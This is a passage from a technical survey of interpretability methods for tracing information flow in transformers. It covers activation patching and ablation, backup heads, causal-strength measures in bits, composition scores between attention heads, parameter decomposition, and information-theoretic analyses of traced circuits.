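A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The prompt first announced that the code would follow a certain marker, then gave some filler, then the marker and code. In the hardest cases, the code was at least 32 positions outside the final window, so it had left the cache before the question began. When the filler between announcement and marker was shorter than the window, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. When it was at least 512 tokens, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models stayed close to chance.

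Glimmer and Mistral both normally use sliding-window attention, which may have trained them to pass information along. But the models also differ in size and training, so DeLise and Cromelin don't claim this is the cause. Low scores from other models are also hard to interpret, because a rolling cache discards the first tokens, which often serve as attention sinks. Removing them can disrupt a model even if the information is still there.

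Patching can show more directly that intermediate positions carry useful content. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model had to recall a number from a fact and add it to another number after a row of 100 meaningless dots. The experimenters replaced the keys and values at the dots with those from a problem with a different fact. The other problem's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. The dots therefore carried information that the model used, although the unpatched positions usually kept it from switching to the other answer.

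The effect of blocking attention also depends on the layer. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that average accuracy across 21 models fell from 69.26% to 42.46% when the answer options could not attend to the passage they were about. But in *METER* (2026), blocking the same kind of link only from layer 25 onwards had no effect on Qwen3-4B. If a knockout in late layers has no effect, the information may already have moved.

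*Beyond the Opening* (2026) examined how the first word of a reasoning model's reasoning, such as "First" or "Okay", affects the length of what follows. Blocking attention to that word at selected later positions reduced the difference in length between openings by 51–96%. The opening word therefore continues to affect the reasoning directly, not only through the words that immediately follow it.

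### Unnatural activations

An intervention may create activations that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such activations with a wide range of intervention methods, and showed that they can trigger pathways that are normally dormant. The model may then give the expected answer through a pathway it does not normally use. Researchers have disputed how often this happens in practice, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts.

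Choosing a suitable replacement can reduce the problem. Wang et al. got noisy results when they set a head's output to zero, possibly because later parts of the network rely on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but preserves information about the grammar.

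*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a neighbouring position as a control. Interventions there moved activations about as far from their original values as interventions at the position of interest, but the effects on the model's stated confidence were markedly different. If the interventions had only caused general disruption, they would probably have had similar effects at both positions.

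### Backups and counterweights

Removing a head can fail to reveal a real path when other heads carry the same information. If either of two heads can deliver "Mary" to the output, removing the one the model was using changes nothing. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, made up for much of the loss.

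Testing heads one at a time barely detects these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads in GPT-2 Small by importance and calculated how often a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head. The result was 60% when the heads were removed individually, compared with 50% expected by chance. It rose to 94% when the heads were ranked by how much their importance increased after the name movers were removed.

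Some of what looks like backup after an ablation may be the loss of another head's opposing effect. Suppose the name movers add 4 to the logit difference and another head always subtracts half of what they add. Removing the name movers then lowers the logit difference by only 2, because the other head no longer has anything to subtract. This can look as if the model had repaired half the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing heads in the indirect-object task work this way and are already active in the intact model.

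*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested Pythia-410M by removing ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text. As the experimenters removed more of these heads, the heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, and backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this increase.

### Measuring interventions in bits

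A change in accuracy or logit difference does not measure an amount of information. A head that carries one bit could shift the logit difference by 0.1 or by 10, depending on the size of the weights applied to its output.

Accuracy can sometimes give a lower bound on how many bits of information the cache contains. In DeLise and Cromelin's task, identifying the correct code among four equally likely ones requires two bits. By Fano's inequality, Glimmer's accuracy of 95.4% means that the cache contained at least 1.66 bits about which code was correct, and an accuracy of 62.9% means at least 0.46 bits. Low accuracy gives no upper bound, since the model may fail to use information that is present.

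Another approach is to calculate mutual information from interventions. The experimenter sets A to a value drawn at random from its usual distribution, then measures the mutual information between A and B. In the opening example, this gives zero bits if A and B both copy the name from N, and one bit if B copies it from A.

This measure can miss influences that depend on a combination of inputs. Suppose X is a copy of a fair bit Z, and Y is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 otherwise. Without intervention, Y is always 0. If the experimenter sets X at random, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value X has, so the measure is zero even though Y depends on X.

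Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, propose cutting the arrow from X to Y instead. Y then receives an independent random copy X′ with the same frequencies as X, while its other inputs, Z, stay the same. The causal strength of the arrow is

C(X → Y) = average of log₂( P(y | x, z) / Σ(x′) P(x′) · P(y | x′, z) )

In the example, Y is certain to be 0 before the cut and is 0 with probability ½ after it, so the causal strength is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. When X is the only cause of Y, causal strength equals mutual information.

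The cut closely resembles activation patching with replacements from randomly chosen texts. But applying it to whole activations would bring back the problem with lossless activations. If every possible source activation changes the receiver differently, however slightly, the strength equals the full entropy of the source. A link that the model barely uses would then get the same score as one that determines the answer.

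Comparing next-token predictions avoids this. One can patch the same link with activations from many texts, average the resulting predictions, and calculate how far the original prediction diverges from that average. If the model originally gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the patched average is 50% each, the divergence is 0.531 bits. Averaging this divergence over prompts gives a value that cannot exceed the full causal strength, and faint traces that don't affect the prediction add nothing to it.

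The method of Janzing and colleagues assumes a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. A transformer's graph is known exactly, but the result still depends on the choice of texts. Independent replacements can also produce combinations that never occur when the model runs normally, such as an activation from a recipe in the middle of a legal contract. Redundancy remains a problem because two links can each have zero strength when cut alone but positive strength when cut together.

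Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, apply a related idea to all heads at once by mixing each head's output h with random noise ε:

ĥ = λ · h + (1 − λ) · ε

Training sets each head's λ between 0 and 1 to keep the model's predictions close to the original while limiting the information that gets through. Heads with a high λ form the proposed mechanism. Bian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with the indirect-object task and the task with years, and report that it found smaller and more accurate sets of components than earlier methods.

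The information penalty is an upper bound that assumes Gaussian noise and a Gaussian reference distribution, and the values of λ depend on how heavily training weights the penalty. They therefore rank the heads but don't measure their information in bits. If two heads carry the same information, training may preserve one and replace the other with noise, so a low λ doesn't prove that the original model ignored that head.

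## Reading information flow from the weights

An intervention tests one set of prompts at a time. The weights are the same for every prompt, so analyzing them could in principle cover prompts that nobody has tested. This analysis can show which connections between positions a network can make. How much information passes through those connections depends on the activations, so the more recent weight-based methods also use data.

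### Where a head reads and what it moves

An attention head has four learned matrices. The query and key matrices shorten activations to vectors that the head can compare. The value matrix shortens the activation at the source position, and the output matrix expands the result to full length before the head adds it to the receiving column. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues combines the four matrices in pairs. With activations written as rows,

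W(QK) = W(Q) · W(K)ᵀ

W(OV) = W(V) · W(O)

score(t, s) = h(t) · W(QK) · h(s)ᵀ / √k

contribution of s to t = a(t, s) · h(s) · W(OV)

where k is the length of the short vectors, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the softmax turns the scores into the attention weights a(t, s). The query-key matrix W(QK) determines where the head reads, and the output-value matrix W(OV) determines what it moves.

In GPT-2 Small, activations have 768 numbers and each head's value vectors have 64, so a head can transfer at most 64 independent directions of the source activation. A change orthogonal to these directions does not reach position t through that head's output-value matrix.

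In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this split to interpret very small models directly from their weights. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, each head reduces to two tables with an entry for every pair of tokens. One table contains the attention scores between tokens, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so they looked mainly at the largest ones. Most heads copied tokens, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next.

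The tables also predict mistakes. Where a head reads depends on both the source token and the token at the receiving position, but what it moves depends only on the source token. If a head uses "keep" to make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors without searching through the model's output.

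### Composition scores and induction heads

With two layers, a later head can read what an earlier head wrote. An induction head, which continues repeated sequences, depends on this. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches another "D":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "urs" attends one position back and writes into the column that the preceding token was "D".
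2. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "D" looks for positions whose preceding token was "D".
3. The key at "urs" matches, so the head attends there.
4. The head's output-value matrix copies "urs", which makes "urs" likelier as the next token.

Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't rely on knowing which words usually go together.

Elhage and colleagues measure how well one head's output fits another head's input with a composition score:

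score(A, B) = ‖A · B‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An earlier head (1) can affect a later head (2) in three ways, each with its own product:

| Composition | What the earlier head changes | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Query | What the later head looks for | W(OV, 1) · W(QK, 2) |
| Key | Which positions match | W(QK, 2) · W(OV, 1)ᵀ |
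| Value | What the later head copies | W(OV, 1) · W(OV, 2) |

A toy induction head has only key composition. Let the vocabulary be A and B, and let activations have four numbers. The first two mark the current token, as (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the last two are an empty slot. The previous-token head copies the first two numbers of its source into the slot. The induction head compares the first two numbers at its own position with the slot at earlier positions, and copies the first two numbers from wherever it finds a match. Each matrix then has two entries of 1 and otherwise zeros, so its norm is √2. The product for key composition also has two entries of 1, which gives

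√2 / (√2 · √2) = 0.71

The other two products are zero because the induction head's queries and values never read the slot.

Even two perfectly matched heads score only 1/√n when they share n equally strong directions and use no others. Unrelated heads score above zero, since randomly oriented matrices in 768 dimensions score about 1/√768, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

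In the two-layer model, the strongest links were key composition between a previous-token head and several induction heads. The first diagram showed almost no other composition, but a bug was later found in the code. To save time, the code had changed the order of the matrices in the product, which preserves eigenvalues but can change the norm. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

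### Narrow channels in GPT-2

Composition scores were much less useful in a full language model. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed them for pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier interventions on the indirect-object task had shown to be connected. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions but share only one. Their score is about 0.039, barely above the 0.036 expected by chance. If we instead score each of the first head's 64 directions against the second head, the shared direction scores 0.125 and the others stay near 0.036.

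Merullo and colleagues made this kind of split with the singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of components that each read from one direction and write to one direction. This made the connections between heads stand out. In one S-inhibition head, which signals to name movers which name to avoid, a single component scored five standard deviations above the head's average. Another head, which detects repeated tokens, connected to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components.

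Interventions confirmed that the model uses these channels. In most of the heads tested, removing the best-scoring component reduced the name mover's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although in one head it made little difference. When the group replaced a head's output with different points along the component's line, the name mover's attention switched between the first and second names in the sentence, regardless of what the names were. The channel therefore conveys a position in a list, which agrees with the patching results from Wang's group.

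The same channels may limit how well the model handles longer lists. In another task, the prompt listed several objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to name the missing one. The group varied the outputs of three components together and found a separate region of values for each place in the list. The regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. Choosing values from the correct region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The group had to know the missing object's place in the list to choose the values, so the gain shows what the channel could convey if the model set it correctly.

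The method failed on the best-known case of key composition. In GPT-2, no component stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head. The method also has trouble with rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use. The embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so each distance between two tokens has its own query-key matrix.

A high score also doesn't show what a connection does. Merullo and colleagues found a previously unknown connection to a name mover from a head that seemed to attend to plausible continuations of the text. Adding this head's signal to the residual stream slightly raised the name mover's attention to those words on average, but the effect varied across examples.

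### Learning the components

The singular value decomposition produces perpendicular components, at most 64 for a head in GPT-2 Small. A network may use more mechanisms than that, with overlapping directions, and one mechanism may be spread across several heads. Parameter decomposition instead learns the components. With activations now written as columns, so that a matrix W turns input x into W · x, it approximates each weight matrix as

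W ≈ Σ(c) u(c) · v(c)ᵀ

Component c reads direction v(c) and writes direction u(c), and there can be more components than the weight matrix has rows or columns. The components are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) used this method to recover the two-step induction mechanism in a toy model and to find components in GPT-2 Small for concepts such as golf and basketball.

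In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed an entire four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training.

Bushnaq and colleagues mainly changed the test for whether a component is unnecessary on a given input. The earlier method removed supposedly unnecessary components at random, in whole or in part, and checked that the output stayed the same. Their method searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most. This search is more likely to expose two components that cancel each other, since removing only one of them changes the output even though removing both does not.

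The components in attention layers typically spanned several heads. For example, one query component responds to certain linking verbs and works with a key component to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Scores for pairs of whole heads can split up a mechanism like this or mix it with others. To test their understanding, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

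*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that the weights alone cannot determine the right components, because a matrix can be decomposed in many ways. The paper uses activations to choose among these decompositions. A shared code describes the activation at each position as a combination of a few features, and each feature also switches one weight component on or off. The active components must reproduce the matrix's output at that position.

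Cao and colleagues compared this method with Bushnaq's on one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, using 2 billion tokens of training data and an average of 32 active components per token. For Gemma, they gave a language model four examples on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for the new method and 20% of the time, chance level, for Bushnaq's. Part of the gap seems to come from the training signal, since Bushnaq's method partly relies on changes in the model's final output, many layers away. Adding a local reconstruction target to Bushnaq's method improved its components but did not close the gap.

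Cao and colleagues also propose a score for the link between two components that combines weights with data:

interaction(1, 2) = average[ g(2) · e(1) ] · ( u(1) · v(2) )

The first factor averages the strength of component 1's output, e(1), over the occasions when component 2 is active (g(2) = 1 rather than 0). The second factor measures whether component 2 reads the direction that component 1 writes, as in a composition score. This score recovered much of the mechanism for the indirect-object task without using its known parts as training labels.

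The average could miss a signal that is positive for some inputs and negative for others. If a component outputs +5 for the first name and −5 for the second, and the two names are equally common, the score is zero even though the link carries one bit. The position signal that Merullo's group found in GPT-2 is like this, unless the decomposition assigns its two directions to separate components. Averaging the squared output would avoid the cancellation.

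Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. OpenAI researchers who trained such models in 2025 found that greater sparsity made the mechanisms simpler but the models less capable. They also struggled to keep the mechanisms readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

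### Which positions can reach an activation

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, ask what a transformer of a given size could learn to transmit, before anyone has trained it. They give each position t and layer l an information set I(t, l), which lists the input positions whose content is still accessible there. At the input, I(t, 0) contains only t. Each attention layer can then enlarge the set in one of three ways:

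- **Retrieval by content:** position t gains the set of the position with the highest attention score, for each head.
- **Retrieval by position:** it gains the sets of certain fixed positions, such as the first three, whatever tokens they hold.
- **Global aggregation:** it gains every input position.

In the induction example, "urs" has access to the set {first "D", "urs"} after the first layer. The second layer passes this set to the new "D", which then has access to three positions. Under retrieval by content, a layer with H heads can multiply the size of the largest set by at most H + 1.

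In a lossless transformer, the exact information set would contain the whole prefix from the first layer on. Yu and colleagues count only what later layers can decode at a reasonable cost, which makes their sets closer in spirit to usable information. If a set contains |I| positions of d numbers each, and the activation has E numbers, they estimate that encoding and decoding the set to within an error ε takes a number of parameters proportional to

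ε^(1 − |I| · d / E)

With 8 positions, 4 numbers per position and an activation of 16 numbers, the exponent is −1, so halving the error doubles the number of parameters. With 16 positions the exponent is −3, so halving the error multiplies the number of parameters by eight.

The second part of the framework counts comparisons. For a target that is the sum of D separate maxima, each taken over all pairs of tokens, it predicts that a two-layer model needs D heads in each layer. Yu and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens with D from 2 to 6. With D heads in both layers, the normalised error was around 0.00001. With one fewer head in either layer, it was between 0.001 and 0.01.

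In a harder task, the model had to find the three vectors whose sum was closest to zero. The number of triples grows with the cube of the sequence length, and the framework predicts that no transformer of fixed size can continue to solve the task as sequences get longer. In the experiment, the normalised error exceeded 0.85 at 16 tokens and approached 1 beyond 32 tokens. An error of 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average. Three model sizes did almost equally badly, but this is weak evidence about large models because all three had only two layers and at most 48 numbers per activation.

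The framework tracks positions but does not assign them a number of bits. Its transformers have no causal mask and collect their answer at a special extra token. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the three kinds of transfer come from artificial tasks and may not describe real models well.

### The same weights can carry different amounts of information

A linear channel shows exactly how weights and activations combine. Let x be a Gaussian input with covariance matrix Σ, and let the receiver get y = W · x plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each direction. Then

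I(x; y) = ½ · log₂ det( identity + W · Σ · Wᵀ / σ² )

The information depends on W and Σ together. If the inputs are independent and each has its own output, the formula becomes a sum with one term for each input:

½ · log₂( 1 + gain² · variance / σ² )

Suppose there are two such inputs and the noise has variance 1:

| Weight | Gain | Input variance | Gain² · variance | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
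| Strong | 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 |

The strong weight accounts for 99.9% of the sum of squared weights but only 11% of the information. If the two inputs exchanged variances, the strong weight would carry 4.91 bits and the weak one almost nothing. A different kind of text could have a similar effect without any change to the weights. Input variance alone is just as misleading, because an input carries no information through a weight of zero, however large its variance.

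The formula applies to an attention head only when its attention weights are fixed. The effective gain from position s to position t is then the attention weight a(t, s) times the output-value matrix, so a gain of 3 shrinks to 0.03 if the head gives position s 1% of its attention. In practice the attention weights vary with the text, and they can't be computed from the query-key matrix without the activations.

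The noise is also an assumption, since a transformer's layers are deterministic. Reducing its standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raises the two values in the table to 1.66 and 3.33 bits. If the input isn't Gaussian, the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, an input that is either +10 or −10 with equal probability has a variance of 100. With a gain of 3 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 4.91 bits, but the input can't carry more than 1 bit.

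### Calculating the information in a traced circuit

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced how a small model works and then calculated how much information one part of it carries. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different ten-state Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. To predict well, a model can either estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence so far or identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use the probabilities learned for that chain.

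The group traced both mechanisms by intervention. They replaced the vector passed along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences, then measured the change in the model's predictions. Models that estimated the probabilities used a form of induction head. Models that recalled a memorised chain used a different circuit:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state into each column.
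2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, which gives a "task vector" φ.
4. The second MLP combines φ with the current state to predict the next one.

In symbols, φ ≈ (1/n) · Σ λ( s(i−1), s(i) ), where s(i) is the state at position i and n is the number of pairs. The first MLP is needed because attention can only add the two states' vectors, and an average of such sums depends only on how often each state occurs. For example, the sequences 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, repeated many times, have the same proportions of 0s and 1s but different pairs.

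Gibson and colleagues used patching to show that the model uses φ. They took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into a run on a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted the next state from the second sequence's current state, using the first chain's transition probabilities.

The group then calculated the mutual information between φ and the identity of the chain without recording task vectors from ordinary sequences. Ten states form only 100 ordered pairs, so they ran the model on every pair and recorded the first MLP's output, which gave them a complete table of λ. They used each chain's known probabilities to work out how often each pair should occur, and from these frequencies they calculated the mean and covariance of φ over 128 transitions. They then treated φ as Gaussian and estimated the information from simulated draws. The estimate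 rose during training towards log₂ K bits, the amount needed to identify the chain.

The calculation depends on several approximations. It treats the pairs in a sequence as independent, although each pair shares a state with the next. It also keeps only the leading directions of λ, enough to preserve 90% of the variance. Gaussian mutual information doesn't depend on the scale of a direction, so dropping a low-variance direction can lower the estimate as much as dropping a high-variance one. For K = 64, the estimate fell late in training as the number of retained directions dropped. The researchers considered this an artefact and left K = 64 out of their figure.

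Results from a simplified version of the circuit suggest that the information in φ does not limit memorisation. Adding a hidden layer to the part that builds φ hardly changed how many chains the network could memorise. Removing one from the part that reads φ cut that number by a factor of ten, so using the chain's identity was harder for this network than encoding it.

### How the three approaches compare

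Activation statistics, interventions and weight-based analyses need different data and fail in different ways:

| | Activation statistics | Interventions | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Often thousands of texts or more | Often a few hundred prompts, with suitable replacements | None for composition scores; up to billions of tokens for learned components |
| Dependence on the input distribution | Complete: a new corpus can change every value | Results hold for the prompts and replacements tested | None for composition scores, but they ignore how often the model uses a link |
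| Causal standing | Show dependence, which may come from a shared source | Directly test the effect of a change | Show possible routes, which need an intervention to confirm |
| Treatment of nonlinearity | Include its effects, though linear and Gaussian estimators miss some of them | The model itself computes it | Exact only for linear steps; attention weights and MLPs also depend on activations |
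| Scale so far | Models with tens of billions of parameters | Models with up to 70 billion parameters | All of a 67-million-parameter model; single matrices in models of up to 8 billion |
| Typical error | Mistaking estimator bias or a shared input for transmission | Missing a route because a backup replaces it, or creating unnatural activations | Overrating a strong weight with little input, or overlooking a weak one with a lot |
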